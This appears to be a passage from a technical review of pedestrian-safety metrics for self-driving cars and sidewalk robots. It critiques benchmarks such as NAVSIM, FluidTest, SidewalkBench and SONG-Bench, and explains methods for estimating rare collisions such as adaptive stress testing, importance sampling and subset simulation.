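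The NAVSIM score was a much better predictor of the closed-loop driving score. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, and the collision term alone had only 0.45. Multiplying progress by drivable area compliance, with collisions left out, still gave 0.90. The collision term could do little to separate the planners because all eight scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on avoiding collisions. The 0.90 correlation is therefore good evidence that the NAVSIM score predicts which planners get along the route, but it provides hardly any evidence that the score predicts which ones hit people.

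The clearest outlier was SafeDrive, which had the best results of the eight planners on collisions, road-keeping and time to collision. It came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that their scoring protocol for these planners reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit.

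The driving score is also flawed as a safety measure. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score for a route by 0.50. Under the stricter of the benchmark's two protocols, each slow-driving penalty multiplies it by 0.70, so two of these penalties (0.49 combined) lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

Multiplying by zero also affects only the scene in which the collision occurs, and benchmarks then average over scenes, so rare collisions have little effect on the final score. Suppose planner X never collides and scores 0.80 on progress and 1 on everything else. Its score is (5 + 2 + 4) ÷ 12 = 0.917 in every scene. Planner Y scores 0.85 on progress but collides in ten scenes out of 1,000. Its mean is 0.99 × (5 + 2 + 4.25) ÷ 12 = 0.928, so Y ranks higher. In this example, a gain of just over 0.02 in progress offsets one collision in every 100 scenes. The obvious remedy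 is to publish the number of collisions beside the average.

Another weakness of replay is that recorded pedestrians respond to the original car, not to the new trajectory. A replay can therefore show the car hitting someone who would have jumped back, or show a person walking safely out of the way when they would have frozen in the middle of the road.

### FluidTest: asking people whether a plan adds danger

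Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, ask human annotators to compare a planner's proposed path with the recorded path of a human driver at the same moment, which they call the expert trajectory. In their method, FluidTest, an annotator sees both paths drawn on the car's camera images, with one second of earlier video, and answers yes, no or not sure to whether the planner's path adds a threat that the expert's does not. Each comparison takes about five to seven seconds on average.

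If the answer is yes, software identifies the type of threat. The researchers listed 32 types based on California's driver handbook, including failing to yield to a pedestrian, heading toward a parked vehicle and driving on the wrong side of the road. One AI model proposes threats from the list, and a second checks each of them against a decision graph, a fixed series of questions about visible evidence. For an unsafe lane change, the second model checks first whether the car changed lanes, then whether it had enough room, and then whether it had a legitimate reason. A third model reviews the result and passes unresolved cases to people. The main score is the no-added-threat rate, the share of scenes in which the planner's path adds none of the 32 threats.

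The researchers applied this to 151 scenes from a Waymo collection of unusual and difficult driving situations. They tested three planners: Poutine, built on a vision-and-language model; RAP, a more conventional network that plans directly from camera images; and VMA, their own planner. Higher values are better in every column except error.

| Planner | Mean error over 5 s (m) | No added threat | No collision threat | No priority threat | No driving-quality threat |
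|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| VMA | 2.46 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| RAP | 2.62 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

The two measures give exactly opposite rankings. Poutine had the lowest displacement error but also the lowest no-added-threat rate, with 65% of its paths adding at least one threat. RAP had the highest error and the best rate. A small displacement can add a threat if it is in the wrong direction. In the paper's examples, one path drifts slightly left toward a row of traffic cones, and another drifts onto the double yellow line in the middle of the road.

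The 65% figure overstates the danger, because the 32 threats include crawling along for no reason, pointless lane changes and hesitant merges, which are mostly poor driving rather than danger. Poutine had a driving-quality problem in 33% of scenes and a collision threat in 17%. The reversal still holds for collision threats alone, where Poutine did worst, with threats in about 26 scenes, and RAP did best, with about 14. It doesn't hold for priority, where RAP did worst. The results table doesn't separate failures to yield to pedestrians from other failures, so we can't tell from it which planner was safest around pedestrians.

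The comparison also covers only three planners, and if error and threats were unrelated, the two rankings would be exactly reversed one time in six. The gap between Poutine and RAP, 21 scenes out of 151, is probably too large to be due to chance in the selection of scenes, but VMA and RAP differ by only three scenes. The researchers tested their own reconstruction of Poutine because its developers had not released their code.

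The labels have limits as well. Five annotators labelled Poutine's paths for the consistency check. The three who were researchers on the project gave the same answer in 79% of scenes. The other two, who had not received the additional examples used to align the researchers' judgments, agreed less. The agreement may therefore partly reflect a view, shared within the project, of what counts as a threat. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to standardise training for future annotators. They also removed scenes with obvious uncertainty about what would happen next, which may have excluded some of the hardest encounters with pedestrians.

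The researchers also argue that FluidTest finds scenes that are hard for every planner, because Poutine failed in 73% of the scenes in which RAP failed. For the worst 10% of scenes by displacement error, the overlap was only 56%. But this comparison favours FluidTest, which flagged about half of all scenes for Poutine. An overlap of around 50% would therefore be expected by chance, compared with only 10% for two random selections of 10%. When the researchers compared the worst half of scenes by displacement error, the overlap rose to 61%, which is still below FluidTest's 73%.

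Within a single planner, larger displacement errors were associated with more threats, especially when the researchers measured the errors over five seconds rather than three. This fits Waymo's result for a single family of networks. The relation was weaker across different planners. A score based on human ratings of alternative paths did no better. Even among the highest-rated paths, 40% added a threat. One of these paths failed to give way to a cyclist the expert driver had clearly waited for.

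FluidTest is still an open-loop method. It evaluates a planned path against one driver's choice, without testing how people on the street would respond. It is probably most useful for finding bad plans that an average has hidden, and it takes few resources to do this.

### Counting large errors

A simpler fix is to report the exceedance rate, which is how often the error exceeds a limit. Avineri and colleagues did this for pedestrians filmed by drone at one intersection in Aachen, Germany. Their forecaster used 1.6 s of a person's path to predict the next 2.4 s. They also changed its training to give 20% more weight to squared errors beyond 1 m along either axis, and then added time to collision and the locations of crossings as inputs.

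Together the changes cut the mean error by 12%, from 0.210 to 0.184 m, and the number of forecasts with an average error above 1 m by 57%, from 247 to 107 out of 59,095. Judged by the mean alone, the improvement would seem minor. But even the best version's predicted position at the end of the 2.4 s was more than 1 m off in 9.6% of forecasts.

The researchers started a new forecast every 0.2 s, so many of the 59,095 forecasts come from the same encounters. A single pedestrian who stayed in view for 30 s would supply 131 of them. In principle, one or two people behaving oddly could account for all 107 large errors. A count of people with at least one large error would be easier to interpret. The researchers also chose their training settings by counting large errors in trial runs and describe no separate validation data, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

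The choice of limit can change which forecaster ranks first. With a limit of 1 m, imaginary forecaster A has an exceedance rate of 0% and B has 1%, so A, the safer one, ranks first. With a limit of 0.25 m, A's rate rises to 100% while B's stays at 1%, so B ranks first. Avineri and colleagues say that their 1 m limit is a practical choice, not a tested boundary between safe and unsafe. An exceedance rate also counts errors toward and away from the machine equally. Planners trained on clearance avoid this fault.

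### Measuring error where paths cross

Another option is to calculate the error only for risky encounters. Bouzidi and colleagues selected 50 such scenes. For each moment, they estimated when each party would reach the point where their paths would cross, by dividing its distance from that point by its speed. They kept scenes in which the two arrival times were within about 3 s of each other. For example, a scene would qualify if a car was 20 m from the crossing point at 10 m/s and a pedestrian was 3 m from it at 1.5 m/s, since both would arrive in 2 s.

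The forecasters did worse on these scenes. Wayformer's best-of-six error was 0.87 m on the selected scenes, about 50% higher than the 0.57 m on the full set of recordings from the same source. Suppose 50 of forecaster B's 1,000 encounters are risky. B's overall mean error is 0.248 m wherever its ten 5 m errors fall, but its mean error on the risky encounters is 1.16 m if all ten are among them and 0.20 m if none are.

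Risky encounters should be selected by the situation, not by the size of the error, so that every forecaster is tested on the same ones. The selection can still leave out relevant pedestrians. A pedestrian who waits at the kerb throughout has a speed of zero and therefore no arrival time, so this filter would miss her even if a forecaster wrongly predicted that she would step out. The smaller group also brings back the sample-size problem, since 50 encounters are enough to reveal an error that occurs in ten of them but are unlikely to reveal one that occurs once in 5,000.

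### Scoring the decision to stop

The most direct fix is to check what the robot would have done. Taiwo and Ekechi placed stationary simulated robots, round and 0.3 m in radius, on a 1 m grid over the recorded scenes. At every annotated moment, each robot had to stop if a pedestrian's clearance was below 0.5 m and could otherwise proceed. They then compared the decisions based on the pedestrians' true positions with those based on positions estimated from the video.

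Their best method placed people with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.59 m in the Zara01 scene and 0.51 m in the Hotel scene. Although the error was lower in Hotel, the robots failed to stop in 77.5% of the dangerous moments there, compared with 56.7% in Zara01.

This happened because position error covers only the people the software detected, and the robot doesn't stop for people the software missed. The method produced a position for 40% of the annotated moments in Zara01 and 16% in Hotel. In Hotel, 64.2 of the 77.5 percentage points of missed danger came from people with no position estimate, and the other 13.3 came from wrong estimates. Forecasting benchmarks have the same gap, since they usually start from annotated positions and so don't test a forecaster on people the sensors missed.

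Like a collision count, a missed-danger rate should be reported with a measure of excess caution, in this case unnecessary stops. Taiwo and Ekechi show why with a short proof. A robot that ignores how far a person is from the camera and measures only the sideways distance cannot overestimate the true distance, so given exact positions it never misses a danger. In Zara01, though, only 19% of its stops were necessary. Measuring the full distance and adding a safety margin that grew with the uncertainty of the estimate was a better compromise. This cut missed danger in Zara01 from 56.7% to 37.9%, but the share of stops that were necessary fell from 64.5% to 27.3%.

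None of these percentages describes a real robot. The cameras looked down from a height, a view the researchers had not trained the detector on, and a robot at street level would miss different people for different reasons. The 0.5 m limit was again a choice. The people in the video had no robot to walk around, and a stationary robot's decisions have no effect on what it meets next. Testing such effects requires a simulator in which both the robot and the pedestrians move.

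## Crowd and sidewalk simulators: what success and collision rates show

Simulators in which both the robot and the pedestrians move usually produce two main figures, the success rate (the share of runs in which the robot reaches its goal) and the collision rate. *SidewalkBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports both for nine navigation models on simulated city sidewalks. The models steer a four-wheeled delivery robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s, using only images from one camera. Five of them (ViNT, NoMaD, MBRA, CityWalker and InternVLA-N1) learned from mixed navigation data. The other four (MIMIC, S2E, FlowPilot and OpenPilot) learned from 50 to 1,000 hours of recordings of people driving robots along real sidewalks by remote control.

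### Overtaking and crossing pedestrians

The benchmark has 330 short routes without pedestrians, 105 long routes, and 800 tests with pedestrians, 100 for each of eight behaviours. In most of these 800 tests, the robot has to cover 10 to 20 m within 60 s without hitting anything or leaving the sidewalk. Each model ran every test five times with different random seeds, for 500 runs per behaviour. The table shows the averages for the nine models.

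| What the pedestrians do | Success (%) | Robot hits a pedestrian (%) | Minimum distance, successful runs (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake the robot from behind | 43.2 | 9.1 | 0.92 |
| Stand in the way | 32.3 | 21.4 | 1.08 |
| Cut across from the side | 19.8 | 41.6 | 1.07 |
| Walk straight at the robot | 17.4 | 38.8 | 1.01 |
| Stand talking in a group | 17.2 | 38.0 | 0.92 |
| Stand in a queue | 12.3 | 45.7 | 0.83 |
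| Share a crosswalk with the robot | 3.8 | 57.2 | 0.66 |
| Gesture to the robot to stop | 1.7 | 21.3 | 1.27 |

The gap between overtaking and crossing is widest for OpenPilot, the model with the most sidewalk training. When a pedestrian overtook it, OpenPilot succeeded in 95.2% of runs and hit nobody. On crosswalks with pedestrians, it never succeeded and hit someone in 99.8% of runs. It succeeded in 95.2% of runs on empty crosswalks, so the crosswalk alone doesn't explain the failures. Liu and colleagues point out that a robot has plenty of time to make room for someone coming from behind. On a crosswalk, people can approach from both directions while the robot has to stay between the lines and find the ramp at the far end.

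Part of the gap may come from differences between the routes. The average success rate was higher with an overtaking pedestrian (43.2%) than on straight sidewalks with no pedestrians (38.5%). Adding a pedestrian is unlikely to make a route easier, so the overtaking routes were probably simpler in some other way.

These are also not collision rates for a real street, because the researchers scripted the pedestrians to force the robot to react. In the test with a pedestrian cutting across, for example, they set the person's speed so that the robot would hit them if it kept going. They acknowledge that such behaviour is less common in real life. The benchmark's overall rate depends on how many tests of each kind it contains, and a city would have a different mix of these situations.

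The definition of success also varies between tests. A robot fails the group test if it passes between two people talking, even if it doesn't touch them. In the gesture test, the robot has to stop within 3 m of the pedestrian, so one that drives safely around the person fails. CityWalker had the best gesture score, 11.6%, but that may be because it often stops anyway. On the long routes, it froze far more often than any other model and averaged only 0.34 m/s.

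### Few finishes and few collisions

The table below shows each model's results averaged over the eight behaviours. The last column covers runs that ended some other way, such as by leaving the sidewalk, hitting an object or running out of time.

| Model | Success (%) | Hit a pedestrian (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPilot | 40 | 45 | 16 |
| S2E | 37 | 42 | 21 |
| FlowPilot | 34 | 50 | 16 |
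| MIMIC | 25 | 67 | 8 |
| MBRA | 10 | 43 | 47 |
| InternVLA-N1 | 9 | 17 | 74 |
| NoMaD | 7 | 19 | 73 |
| CityWalker | 4 | 23 | 73 |
| ViNT | 0.3 | 1 | 99 |

ViNT had by far the best collision results of any model, but most of its runs probably ended before it got near a pedestrian. On straight routes without pedestrians, it covered 15% of the distance on average, and on the long routes it left the sidewalk about once every 4.6 m. OpenPilot finished more often than any other model, but its collision results were among the worst. In the overtaking tests, neither ViNT nor OpenPilot hit anyone in 500 runs, but ViNT never reached the goal.

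InternVLA-N1 is built on a large vision-language model, a general network trained on images and text, and its only instruction was "Follow the sidewalk". When a pedestrian walked straight at it, it hit them in 8.4% of runs, compared with 45.6% for S2E. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that such models may be useful for understanding social situations. However, in the same test, NoMaD, a much smaller model with no language component, hit the pedestrian in 8.2% of runs. InternVLA-N1 also left the sidewalk about every 10 m on the long routes.

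One way to allow for early endings is to count only the runs that ended in success or a pedestrian collision. With a pedestrian walking straight at the robot, InternVLA-N1 hit someone in 31% of those runs (8.4% of all runs, out of the 27.2% that ended in either outcome), compared with 51% for S2E. With a pedestrian cutting across, InternVLA-N1 had the higher rate, at 90% compared with 51% for S2E. This correction is rough, since the runs that get that far may be the easier ones, but the results give little support to a general claim that the language model makes the robot safer around people.

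SONG-Bench, a test in photorealistic reconstructions of real scenes, shows a similar pattern. *SONG* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that NoMaD hit people in 3% of the easy episodes and none of the hard ones, but failed by hitting objects in 73.5% of the easy episodes and 96% of the hard ones. The researchers credit NoMaD's training on real-world data for how it handles people. They may be partly right, because another model, SocialNav, hit objects just as often as NoMaD in scenes without people and still hit people in 53.5% of the easy episodes. But a robot that has already crashed into a wall can't go on to hit a person, so NoMaD's 0% in the hard episodes is very weak evidence of its safety.

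### Four tests and four definitions of success

*CrowdNav* is a simpler, widely used simulator that gives the planner people's positions directly instead of camera images. In *SoGuDiff*, Schaible, Ji and colleagues (2026) used it to compare their planner with ten others in 500 random scenes, each with up to ten pedestrians. *Arena 5.0* generates hospitals, offices and warehouses and fills them with moving people (Shcherbyna, Kästner and colleagues, 2026, *Demonstrating Arena 5.0*).

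| Test | How pedestrians respond to the robot | Success requires | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SidewalkBench, pedestrian tests | Scripted to force a reaction | Goal in 60 s, no collision, staying on the sidewalk | 500 per model and behaviour |
| CrowdNav-style | Avoid each other, ignore the robot | Goal in time, no collision | 500 per planner |
| SONG-Bench | Fixed paths | Within 1 m of the goal, nobody hit, fewer than five collisions with objects | 500 per model |
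| Arena 5.0 | Steer away from it | Fewer than two collisions | 15 per planner and world |

Under Arena's definition, a robot can hit one person and still be counted as successful. The 2023 community guidelines on evaluating social navigation, by Francis and colleagues, recommend counting collisions with people separately from collisions with walls, and reporting timeouts and stalled time. Arena does measure some useful things the other three leave out, including the robot's top speed while inside someone's intimate space.

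Most planners in the CrowdNav-style test succeeded in more than 90% of scenes, while no model in SidewalkBench averaged more than 40%. The CrowdNav planners never had to find a person in an image or follow a kerb, so the gap doesn't show that they are better. The same design can also score differently in different tests. HEIGHT, a learned crowd planner, collided in 10% of Schaible and colleagues' scenes. In an Arena test with a stricter rule, in which any contact ended the run, it hit people in 19.4%. Schaible and colleagues had retrained HEIGHT for their scenes, while the Arena test used its original weights, so neither figure is a general collision rate for HEIGHT.

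### Distances from successful runs only

SidewalkBench averages minimum distance only over successful runs, which excludes every run in which the robot hit someone. OpenPilot's average minimum distance from pedestrians cutting across its path was 0.94 m in the 34.8% of runs that succeeded, but it hit the pedestrian in another 64.6%. If each of those collisions counts as zero, the average falls to about 0.33 m.

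InternVLA-N1 had the largest distance in the same test, 1.88 m. That figure comes from its 16 successful runs out of 500. The robot hit the pedestrian in 148 of the other runs.

Averaging across models adds to the problem. The 1.08 m average for a pedestrian standing in the way weights each model equally, so ViNT's single successful run, at 1.84 m, counts as much as OpenPilot's 415 successful runs. Weighting the models by their number of successes gives 0.87 m.

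Mean clearance averaged over every moment of every run has a different weakness, because a robot can score well by not moving. Schaible and colleagues tested their planner without its final stage, which adjusts each planned path to what the robot can physically drive. Mean clearance rose from 2.38 to 4.08 m, the highest in any of their tests, while the success rate fell from 96% to 70% and collisions appeared in 4% of runs. The robot kept stalling, and the researchers describe the larger clearance as "reflecting failure, not caution".

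### Time spent in personal space

Many benchmarks report the share of time a robot spends too close to people. SONG-Bench reports personal space compliance, the share of time steps in which the nearest person is at least 0.5 m away. In the easy episodes, the NavDP model had the best compliance, 96.9%, but hit someone in 47.5% of episodes. People steering the robot by keyboard had lower compliance, 90.8%, but hit someone in only 2.5% of episodes.

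This happens because a collision takes very little time. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s toward a pedestrian walking at 1 m/s covers the last half metre in a third of a second, about 1% of a 30 s run, and the contact ends the episode. A robot that follows someone through a narrow doorway for three seconds, 0.4 m behind and without touching them, spends 10% of the run too close and scores much worse.

The CrowdNav-style results show the same mismatch. A learned planner called NaviSTAR spent 8.9% of its time within 1.2 m of a pedestrian, compared with 11.3% for ORCA, a classical rule in which each party adjusts its velocity to avoid the others. But NaviSTAR collided in 16% of scenes and ORCA in 2%. Time in personal space is a reasonable measure of how much a robot crowds people, but a weak indicator of whether it hits them.

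### Pedestrians who always yield or never react

Simulated pedestrians who step aside can make a careless robot look safe. If the pedestrians never react, even a careful robot may have collisions, because a person can walk into it after it has stopped. In SONG-Bench, where pedestrians follow fixed paths, human operators collided with someone in 18.5% of the hard episodes. The operators saw only the robot's camera view, and the robot's top speed of 0.5 m/s left them little chance of getting out of the way.

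*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of simulated pedestrian affects collision rates. Its simulator is built from first-person videos of people walking through cities. Software estimates where the ground is walkable and where each pedestrian goes, and the simulator replays those pedestrians around a robot that can leave the filmed route. The researchers trained three policies, each with a different kind of pedestrian. The first kind was replayed from the videos. The second was "social-force" pedestrians, whom a formula pushes away from nearby people and the robot. The third was controlled by a learned forecaster that takes the robot's movements into account. The researchers then tested each policy with all three kinds of pedestrian, in the same 2,155 episodes. The table gives the percentage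 of episodes in which the robot hit someone.

| Policy trained with | Tested with replayed pedestrians | Tested with social-force pedestrians | Tested with learned pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed pedestrians | 4.4 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Social-force pedestrians | 21.1 | 7.6 | 21.8 |
| Learned pedestrians | 5.7 | 2.3 | 5.2 |

Switching from replayed to social-force pedestrians cut every policy's collision rate by about 60%. The policy trained with social-force pedestrians did worst throughout, possibly because it had learned to expect people to move aside. One policy hit people in 21% of episodes when they didn't make room, but a benchmark that used only social-force pedestrians would have put its collision rate at 7.6%.

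Real people can have the same effect. The 2023 guidelines mention robots that had a good record around their development team but then collided with visitors, probably because the developers had unconsciously learned to keep out of the robots' way.

Replay has a different problem, because it can register collisions even on a path that a person actually walked. Wang and colleagues ran the recorded path of the person holding the camera through the simulator in place of the robot's. The path was collision-free in only 72% of episodes. The simulator registered a collision with a pedestrian in 21% and with a fixed obstacle in 7%.

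Most of these collisions must be errors, since the people filming were surely not bumping into someone in every fifth 20-second clip. The simulator gives the robot a footprint of 0.7 by 0.5 m and treats each pedestrian as a disc 0.5 m across, while real people turn their shoulders and squeeze past. It also estimates everyone's position from a single moving camera, and an error of 20 or 30 cm is enough to turn a close pass into a collision. After longer training, the best policy succeeded in 92.6% of episodes, but this doesn't show that it is better than a person at walking through a crowd, because unlike the people filming, it had trained against the simulator's definition of a collision.

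A replay simulator can still be useful for comparing policies, since they all face the same errors, but its absolute collision rate is much less trustworthy. Every benchmark that replays recorded people could run the same check with almost no extra effort.

Trials with real robots have so far been too small to show which simulator is most accurate. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned FlowPilot on 500 simulated demonstrations of crossing with pedestrians, which raised its success rate in that simulated test from 13.6% to 69%. On a real crosswalk, it succeeded in four of ten trials, up from none of ten. The fine-tuning probably helped, but four successes in ten trials is consistent with a true rate from 17% to 69%. Huang and colleagues present their own fine-tuning results as evidence of the fidelity of the simulator they used. In their trials with one approaching pedestrian, successes rose from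 two in 20 to four in 20, which could easily be due to chance.

### How much 500 runs can prove

OpenPilot hit nobody in its 500 overtaking runs. By the rule of three, its collision rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or one in 167 such encounters. The limit may be higher, because the 500 runs are 100 tests repeated five times. If the random seed made no difference to the outcome, only 100 runs would be independent and the limit would be 3%.

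Schaible and colleagues report a 0% collision rate for their planner, but their table uses whole percentages. Two collisions in 500 runs (0.4%) would also appear as 0%, and the upper limit on the true collision rate would then be about 1.3%.

In the same table, ORCA has a collision rate of 2% and LSTM-RL, another learned planner, has 3%, or about 10 and 15 collisions. The 95% intervals overlap a lot, at roughly 1.1% to 3.6% and 1.8% to 4.9%. If the two planners were equally safe, 25 collisions would split 10 to 15 or more unevenly 42% of the time. Reliably telling a true rate of 2% from one of 3% would take about 3,800 runs per planner.

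Rounding can obscure whether a difference in collision rates is likely to be due to chance. If the table's 0% and 2% stand for 0 and 10 collisions, chance would produce a split this uneven only 0.2% of the time. But they could also stand for 2 and 8 collisions, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 11% of the time.

Wang and colleagues publish confidence intervals for their success rates. In the Arena test, their policy succeeded in 81.2% of 160 scenarios (interval 74.5% to 86.5%) and HEIGHT in 75.0% (67.8% to 81.1%). That overall lead could be due to chance. In the most crowded scenarios the gap was much wider, 74.2% to 53.2%, and is harder to attribute to chance.

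### What a benchmark should publish

Publishing one line of data per encounter, instead of one average per model, would reduce most of these problems. Each line should include the minimum clearance, recorded as zero if there was contact, whether or not the robot later reached its goal. It should also include how the run ended and how far the robot had travelled by then. Readers could then see that ViNT had no collisions because its robots never met a pedestrian.

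For each contact, the line should include both parties' speeds as a rough guide to likely harm. The simulation should also continue after contact to catch failures like the dragging in San Francisco.

Papers should report collision rates with raw counts, uncertainty intervals based on the number of distinct scenarios, and the pedestrian model used. Ideally, a benchmark would test each policy both with simulated pedestrians who make room and with ones who don't.

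Reporting results for each scene would also make small differences easier to judge. Suppose the planner with 15 collisions failed in all ten scenes where the other failed, plus five more. Only those five scenes help show which planner is safer, and the same planner failed in all of them. If the planners were equally safe, a split this one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time, compared with 42% for the difference in totals.

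The 2023 guidelines already call for histograms and outliers for safety measures, but a histogram doesn't show what went wrong. Benchmark developers should also release the logs and video of the worst runs. The worst 1% of 500 runs is only five, so a reader could watch them all.

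## Searching for rare collisions in simulation

A simulated car drives at 11 m/s toward a crosswalk 35 m ahead while a pedestrian sets out to cross, and the failure event is contact between them. The scenario's parameters, which vary from run to run, are how far she starts from the middle of the car's lane, how fast she walks and whether she hesitates on the way. An everyday distribution gives the probability of each combination at real crosswalks. In this example, she starts 2 to 6 m from the middle of the lane and walks at about 1.4 m/s, and one pedestrian in 1,000 stops briefly in the car's path.

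Suppose the car hits someone once in a million of these crossings. The simplest way to measure that rate is plain random testing, also known as Monte Carlo simulation. It draws each crossing from the everyday distribution and divides the number of collisions by the number of runs. With N runs and a true failure probability p, the relative standard error (the typical error as a fraction of p) is about

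1 ÷ √(N × p)

For an error of 10%, N × p has to be 100. The tester needs about 100 collisions, which takes 100 million runs.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, took about 26 hours to run 2,000 simulations of a self-driving truck, or 47 s each. At that speed, 100 million runs would take 150 years on one machine. Running them on many machines, at the $1.20 an hour per machine used in the paper's cost estimates, would cost about $1.6 million for one scenario and one version of the software.

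Three methods need far fewer runs. Adaptive stress testing only finds failures, while importance sampling and subset simulation also estimate how often they happen.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing hands the simulation's random events to a search program. At each time step, the program chooses the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. As *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the problem, it looks for the most probable path that ends in failure:

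maximise P(path), subject to the path ending in contact

A pedestrian who walks steadily makes a path more probable, and one who lunges sideways makes it less so.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, took the method used for aircraft collision avoidance and applied it to a car at a crosswalk. Their car aimed for 25 mph and used a modified car-following formula that reacted only to people already in the road. The search program lost 10,000 points for a run without a collision, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end. The distance penalty allowed the program to improve before it had found any collision. The program also lost a few points at each step, with more unusual choices losing more.

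The researchers simulated three setups: one pedestrian starting 2 m from the middle of the lane, one starting 4 m away, and two approaching from opposite sides. They searched for collisions with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning and with tree search, an older method. Both methods found collisions in all three setups.

With the 2 m start, the pedestrian turned toward the car. The researchers blamed her for the collision and said it revealed nothing for the car's designer to fix. With the 4 m start, she walked almost straight across, and the car hit her because it had ignored her until she stepped off the kerb. That is a design fault, and the researchers suggested looking for people beyond the kerb. But since she did almost nothing unusual, random testing from the same starting point would probably have found this collision quickly.

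The paper says the network needed under 1% of the simulator calls that tree search needed. But its own figures for the 4 m start are 800,000 calls for the network and 1.85 million for tree search, which is 43%. The researchers also multiplied the average number of calls per tree search by 100 to allow for repeated runs. Without that multiplication, tree search needed fewer calls than the network for the 4 m start, while the network needed roughly 6 and 16 times fewer calls than tree search in the other two setups.

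Koren and colleagues proposed counting only collisions for which the car is responsible as failures, which requires a formal rule for assigning blame. Even then, the search wouldn't give a collision rate. It may find a path with a probability of one in a billion, but there could be three such paths or three million, and the rate depends on their combined probability.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling also makes dangerous crossings more common, but then corrects for having done so. The tester draws each crossing x from a new distribution q instead of the everyday distribution p, and weights each failure by the ratio between the two:

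estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ fail(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)

Here fail(x) is 1 if the car hits the pedestrian and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose one in 1,000 pedestrians hesitates, and the car hits one in 1,000 of those who hesitate and no one else. The tester makes half of the simulated pedestrians hesitate, so each run in which the pedestrian hesitates has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. In 200,000 runs, 100,000 pedestrians hesitate and the car hits about 100 of them. The estimated collision rate is 100 × 0.002 ÷ 200,000, or one in a million. The relative error is 10%, as before, but the test needs only one five-hundredth as many runs.

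A cruder approach is to make all the random inputs more variable. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used importance sampling as a comparison method at a simulated crosswalk, doubling the standard deviations of the pedestrian's acceleration and the sensor errors. An acceleration at least four of the original standard deviations above the mean then turns up about once in 44 draws instead of once in 32,000.

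This becomes a problem when a run contains many random draws, because their weights multiply. Doubling the spread of one normally distributed quantity raises the mean squared weight from 1 to about 1.5. Doing the same to 100 such independent quantities raises it to around 10¹⁸, so a few runs account for nearly all the total weight and the estimate is useless. Koren and colleagues' simulation had six random quantities per pedestrian at each time step. A good q must therefore change only the draws that matter for causing a collision.

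The approach has worked for vehicles. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) compared its weighted estimate of the conflict rate with one from plain simulation, and the two converged. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argued that the field's basic difficulty was the combination of rare dangerous events and a very large number of variables.

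A 2023 University of Michigan study used dense reinforcement learning, which removes the long uneventful stretches from driving data and trains on the dangerous moments that remain. The researchers drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles trained this way to make dangerous manoeuvres. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) claims a 99.99% cut in test miles, a factor of 10,000, but the factor in its headline is 1,000. Either would be a large reduction, but it may not carry over to pedestrians because the trained adversaries were vehicles.

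### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) is an introduction to the method. At the crosswalk, it would work like this:

1. Run 1,000 crossings from the everyday distribution and find the clearance that 10% of them fall below, say 3.0 m.
2. Take those 100 crossings and make small random changes to the pedestrian's start, speed and hesitation. Reject any change that takes the clearance back above 3.0 m, and accept the others at a rate that keeps the sample in proportion to the everyday distribution. Continue until there are 1,000 crossings below 3.0 m.
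3. Find the clearance that 10% of the new sample falls below, say 2.1 m, and repeat. The next limits might be 1.4, 0.8 and 0.3 m, and the last is contact.

The failure probability is the product of the steps:

P(contact) = P(below 3.0 m) × P(below 2.1 m, given below 3.0 m) × … × P(contact, given below 0.3 m)

If each of six steps has a probability of 0.1, their combined probability is one in a million. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for each step. Steps with lower probabilities would themselves be rare events, and higher probabilities would require too many steps.

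If all the samples were independent, about 30,000 runs would give a relative error of 10%. The actual number of runs needed is higher because each crossing is a slightly altered copy of an earlier one, but it should still be far below 100 million.

Subset simulation comes from structural engineering, and its published uses in traffic mostly involve vehicles. *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (2016) applied it to aircraft. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), a review of tests for self-driving software, lists a 2025 version that starts from recordings of cars following one another.

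### A commercial planner

Collisions were easy to find with the driving formula that Koren and colleagues tested. Warner and colleagues tested a related formula, which crashed in 40.1% of plain random runs when there was noise in its perception of a vehicle cutting in ahead. The commercial truck planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs of the same kind. By the rule of three, its collision rate under that noise could still be as high as 0.15%.

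The researchers then tried adaptive stress testing and a newer method, diffusion-based failure sampling. The newer method starts with random noise sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative network on them and draws new sequences from it. It moves toward failure in stages, much like subset simulation, but the researchers used it to find collisions and didn't estimate how often they occur.

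After training, stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs and diffusion sampling in about 3%, or nine runs. Those nine collisions are probably more informative, because stress testing kept finding variations on one pattern. Its noise sequences were also much less probable than those from diffusion sampling, although stress testing is meant to find the most likely failure. The reward settings are probably part of the reason, since a smaller penalty for runs without a collision led to fewer but more probable collisions in preliminary trials.

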